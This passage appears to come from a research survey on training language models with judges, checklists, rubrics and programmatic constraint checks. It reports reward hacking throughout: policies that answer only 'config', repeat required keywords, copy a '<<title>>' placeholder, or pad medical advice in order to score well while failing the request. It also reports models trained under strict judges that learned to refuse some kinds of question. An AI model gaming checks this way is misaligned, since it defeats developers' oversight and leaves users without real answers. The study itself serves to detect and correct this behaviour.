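The grader's false acceptances and false rejections both spread when the policy can predict them from the question or from the form of its own answer. A direct test of whether false rejections spread more because they are more predictable found no clear difference. On NQ-open, policies also answered new questions more often when their own judge would have accepted a wrong answer, so they had again learned a rule about kinds of question.

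A judge's preference for a form of answer can be useful. The OLMo judge led Llama to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences. Of the questions that Llama had previously got wrong and now attempted, it answered about a third correctly. By contrast, a grader's information about individual answers helped little on new questions. Policies graded by the answer key, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, or by a judge that could see the correct answer corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than policies trained on their own agreement.

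The experiments also differ in how far the policy could move from the starting model. Yue and Vance penalised this drift quite heavily. In a few runs without the penalty, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 39% with a lenient judge. Wang used no drift penalty. No experiment has varied answer length and the penalty separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

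All the trained models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all the judges were small models that gave a verdict without long reasoning. In three still smaller trained models, doubts about kinds of question also spread, but more weakly. Yue and Vance tried to extend their work to open-ended requests, but the judges' mistaken rejections there didn't cluster in particular categories. The task therefore couldn't test the effect, and they trained no model on it. The results could differ for long answers and for requests without a single correct answer.

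For short factual questions, a developer can look for the danger before training. Yue and Vance suggest counting, for each kind of question, how often the judge rejects the answers that the untrained model gives most consistently. With the strictest judges, the kinds with the most rejections were generally those that Llama later refused most often (a rank correlation of 0.65 over ten kinds). When the judge was as lenient as the answer key, the correlation was only 0.14, because Llama refused too few questions for a reliable ranking. The count can also miss a problem inside a broad category. Questions about capitals, for example, had the fewest rejections of the ten kinds because most concerned familiar countries.

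## Training experiments on instruction constraints

Researchers have trained policies with rewards that don't account for an instruction's constraints, and with rewards that check the constraints but not the request they belong to. A reward model that doesn't account for the word limit in the fraction request may score the 30-word answer higher, and Wen and colleagues found that ordinary reward models often miss such violations. A program that only counts words would give full marks to the reply "Fractions are fun".

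### Checklists compared with ordinary reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing a reward that overlooks constraints. The researchers took requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer each one twice. Four graders then chose between the two answers, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of the model on each grader's choices. The graders were two scalar reward models (ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct prompted to score each answer from 0 to 100, and the same 72B model with a checklist for each request.

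The researchers wrote the checklists by having smaller models answer each request, then asking the judge to list the ways an answer could fail and weight each item by importance. The judge scored every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

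| Grader that chose the training answers | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 76.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

IFEval, FollowBench and InFoBench measure how well the policy follows constraints. AlpacaEval measures how often an automatic judge prefers the policy's answers to another model's, after correcting for length. Training on Skywork's choices gave the highest AlpacaEval score but slightly lowered compliance on IFEval and FollowBench. Training with either reward model still improved compliance on InFoBench, so neither taught the policy to ignore constraints altogether.

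The Skywork policy's prompt-level score on IFEval fell from 72.5% to 68.0% under strict scoring but rose from 75.0% to 75.8% under lenient scoring, which disregards an opening or closing line and some formatting. The policy probably learned to add introductions or formatting that the reward model scored highly but that broke the constraint. On FollowBench, its score fell most on constraints that limit the content of an answer, such as a request to take inflation into account when discussing interest rates. It dropped from 60.0% to 52.8% on these, while the checklist policy's score rose to 66.4%.

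This is indirect evidence about missed constraints, because the researchers didn't measure how often each reward model overlooked a violation in the training pairs. The graders also differ in size and training, and each policy trained on a different subset of the pairs, because the researchers kept the 40% on which its grader's scores differed most. The two runs with the 72B judge make a better comparison, because they differ mainly in the checklist. The checklist run scored 5.0 points higher on FollowBench, and 3.5 points higher when the researchers left out the programs. The researchers caution that differences of about a point on IFEval may be noise.

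Experiments with DPO may also understate the effect of a better or worse reward. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used two methods to train the same policy on the same prompts and programmatic checks. The policy scored 79.7% on IFEval with DPO and 89.7% with group-based reinforcement learning.

### Training on rubrics

Later work has extended the checklist results to other graders. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an 8-billion-parameter reward model that starts from a rubric of general principles and hard rules stated in the prompt. One test compared two answers to a prompt that asked for a description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The reasoning judge RRM-7B wrote that both answers kept to the limit and chose the more detailed one, which had broken it. The rubric model listed the limit as a hard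 rule and rejected that answer.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 79.5 on IFEval after training on the rubric model's choices, compared with 76.0 for the policy trained with Skywork, a grader more than three times as large. But the researchers copied the other policies' scores from the checklist study instead of retraining them, so part of the difference may come from the set-up. The rubric model is also weak at judging single constraints. On the instruction part of RewardBench 2, it picked the compliant answer only 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

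*Autorubric* (2026) used rubric scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on about 320 prompts from the *AdvancedIF* (2025) benchmark, with an average of about seven expert-written criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash scored the responses for about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Compliance on IFEval held steady or rose for eight of nine constraint types. The experiment had no comparison run with an ordinary reward model, so it can't show how much worse the policy would have done if the reward had ignored the criteria. Even strong models have much to gain from such training, since the best frontier model in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) met every expert criterion on only 40.4% of tasks.

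Policies can exploit checklists too. In early runs of the checklist study, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a fitting tone.

In a more serious case, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical advice with a reward that adds up points for each criterion met. The model's score on the kind of criteria used in the reward rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Because the reward is a sum, points for easy extras can make up for a missed decision. Grouping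 the same criteria and giving credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. In writing and dialogue, judges preferred the trained model, so adding up criteria doesn't do this damage everywhere.

### Training on programmatic checks alone

Programs can check many constraints more reliably than a judge can. Pyatkin and colleagues used such checks as the only source of reward. They first built IFBench, a test of 300 prompts with 58 kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They argued that models had overfitted to the 25 kinds in IFEval. For training, they added other constraints to ordinary requests and rewarded the policy for each one that a program confirmed it had met.

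With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy rose from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench and from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also judged how well the answers served the request with the constraint removed, and it rated the untrained policy's answers higher.

One prompt is a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer must have at least 972 words and six highlighted sections, use "interview" at least five times, and include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained policy repeated the five required words in bold over and over, and never mentioned flowers or prices.

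### Released models that comply but answer poorly

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in already released models. They gave frontier models the IFBench requests with and without the added constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

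All the models answered well without the constraints and less well with them. Quality fell most for the models that met the most constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one question without a constraint by giving a substantive explanation, which scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00 for quality but got full marks from the program that checks the constraint. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures instruction following only by IFBench's programmatic scores, so it would count this answer as a success.

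Some constraints unavoidably lower quality. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary under that rule will be worse than the best unrestricted one. But a full explanation can easily contain five numbers, so DeepSeek could have met that constraint without giving a worse answer.

The frontier models differ in size, data and training, and any of these could explain why the most compliant ones lost the most quality. OLMo 3, an open family of models, allows a closer comparison because its developers published checkpoints from successive stages of training. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints, one from after DPO and one from after the reinforcement learning that followed. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint met more constraints but answered the requests less well.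 The reinforcement learning covered other tasks as well as checkable instructions, so the comparison can't establish that the programmatic reward caused the decline.

### Matched training runs

To isolate the cause, Yoon and colleagues trained small models themselves. The five starting policies were Tülu 3 8B and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with each Qwen3 model used once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They trained each policy on the same 95,373 prompts, which had one to five constraints each, and rewarded it for the share of constraints it met.

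On average, the share of IFBench prompts on which the policy met the constraints rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Average quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, and quality fell for all five. When the researchers repeated the training with the same settings and a corrected reward, average quality didn't fall. The prompts and training procedure alone therefore can't explain the decline, which leaves the reward as the cause.

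Yoon and colleagues also separated the prompts by whether the policy had complied before training. On prompts where it had failed the check and now passed, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. Some of that drop could come from the difficulty of meeting the constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the policy had already passed, which means that much of the loss came without any gain in compliance on those prompts.

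One such prompt is to explain what a piece of Python code does without using any word more than five times. The untrained policy gave a sound three-sentence explanation that already met the limit. After training, the policy answered only "config". Another prompt is to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The trained policy wrote the marker before each of the four terms and defined none of them. These policies learned to write very little because a short answer gives a program fewer chances to find a violation. The medical policy's criteria rewarded additions, so it had learned to write far too much.

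### A reward that also considers the request

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The programs check only the first factor, which is the probability that the answer meets the constraints. The second factor is how plausible the answer is as a reply to the request alone. The researchers' method, CALIF, estimates the second factor from $\ell$, the average log-probability per token that the starting model assigns to the answer given only the request.

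One prompt asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The untrained policy's answer had an $\ell$ of −1.25, which corresponds to a typical probability of 29% per token. The policy trained on programmatic checks wrote one sentence about high speeds and then "Every sentence ends with an emoji." That answer had an $\ell$ of −5.05, or 0.6% per token.

Simply rewarding high values of $\ell$ doesn't work, because repetitive text is very predictable. When the researchers tried it with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, its average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, much of it repetition. CALIF therefore rewards a limited range of values. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice:

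1. It answers the request with its constraints. The value of $\ell$ for this answer is the lower limit, $\ell_0$.
2. It answers the request without constraints. The value for this answer is the upper limit, $\ell_1$.

If $v$ is the share of constraints that a new answer meets, its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

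An answer that falls within the range but meets no constraint also gets 0. Suppose the limits for the emoji request were −1.3 and −0.7. A compliant answer would get 1 at −5.05, 1.1 at −0.84, and 0 at −0.3, where it would be suspiciously predictable.

The bonus can't outweigh meeting another constraint, since each of the five constraints is worth 0.2. But it can still have a large effect once a policy complies reliably. If four answers earn 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, group-based training rescales these rewards and treats the answers like two right and two wrong ones.

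Across the five policies, CALIF raised compliance by 7.7 points, from 26.98% to 34.64%, compared with a gain of 18.0 points for the checks alone. Quality was 4.59, close to the original 4.51. The runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with reasoning off, explain the difference in compliance gains.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
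| Programmatic checks | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks and a direct reward for $\ell$ | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower limit, the policy regained all the compliance it had lost, but it again stopped answering properly. Much of the extra compliance under the checks alone therefore probably came from answers that didn't properly address the request. The lower limit may also withhold the bonus from some good answers, because a constraint such as alternating letters forces wording that has low probability under the starting model.

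Yoon and colleagues found that a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model wasn't a substitute. When they raised the penalty until quality returned to 3.98, compliance was only 23.0%, less than a percentage point above its starting value.

CALIF also helped with requirements that no program had checked in training. On three benchmarks with broader criteria, it beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checks alone did so in 14. On AdvancedIF, the 1.7-billion-parameter model met every criterion in 18.1% of cases before training, 12.4% after training on the checks alone and 19.3% after CALIF. The method assumes that the starting model already answers requests well, and its upper limit discourages answers that are more predictable than that model's own. Its quality results come from one automatic judge and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

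### Combining checks with a judge

Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference model to the programmatic reward and used it to score answers that met at least one constraint. Answers that scored above 7, roughly the preference model's average score, gained 1 point, and the rest of these answers lost 0.5. For a prompt with one constraint worth 1 point, a good compliant answer earns 2 points, a poor compliant one 0.5 and a non-compliant one 0, so complying badly still earns some reward.

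*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) split the constraints between programs, which checked length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, which judged everything else, such as style. The reward was the average of the two scores.

| Starting policy | Reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | Programs only | 81.1 → 92.2 | 33.5 → 21.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | Programs and preference model | 81.1 → 86.1 | 33.5 → 31.6 |
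| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | Programs and QwQ-32B | 68.4 → 84.5 | 7.9 → 22.0 |

The preference model prevented most of the loss in general quality, but it also reduced compliance. The policy scored about 30 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 when trained with programs alone. CALIF brought the same starting policy to 29.8, so the two corrections seem to limit compliance to a similar degree. VerIF appears to avoid the trade-off, but its policy had not yet had preference training and had much more room to improve. When Peng and colleagues trained a reasoning model based on Qwen, compliance on IFEval rose from 59.9% to 75.6% and the AlpacaEval score fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

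Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, used a stricter combination, in which the policy gets a reward only if its answer passes an intent check and every constraint check. For the intent check, a language model identifies what the user wants and judges whether the answer provides it. To measure hacking, the researchers wrote prompts designed to elicit cheating. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, a constraint the policy can satisfy by copying the placeholder "<<title>>" from the prompt.

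The intent check reduced the policy's cheating rate on these prompts from 14.5% to 7.6%. With programs alone, the rate reached as high as 65.7%, and a drift penalty didn't prevent high rates in runs without the intent check. A policy trained without the check scored 90.0% on IFEval, so a developer who watched only that benchmark would have considered the training a success. The traps detect only the forms of cheating that the researchers anticipated, so the true rates could be higher.

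Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a bonus based on a judge's scores. They gave the bonus, 0.1, to answers that met at least one constraint and scored above the judge's average. The judge was either the starting policy or Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stronger model.

| Added to the programmatic checks | Tülu 3 8B: constraints met | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints met | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
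|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Starting policy as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Stronger judge | 26.9% | 5.43 | 41.0% | 5.32 |

The stronger judge produced the best quality for both policies, and CALIF produced the highest compliance. The quality scores may favor the judges somewhat, because the researchers used the same grading prompt for the reward and the evaluation. CALIF's clearer advantage is efficiency, since it needs no second model or written judgments during training.

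Training a policy with a mixed reward on one kind of constraint doesn't ensure that it will follow other kinds. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImpRIF*, trained Qwen3-32B on constraints that it had to infer, with a reward that combined program checks, judged criteria and a judge's assessment of the reasoning. After training, the model met every constraint on 43.9% of their own test prompts, up from 21.4%. Its score on FollowBench rose only from 71.6% to 71.7%.
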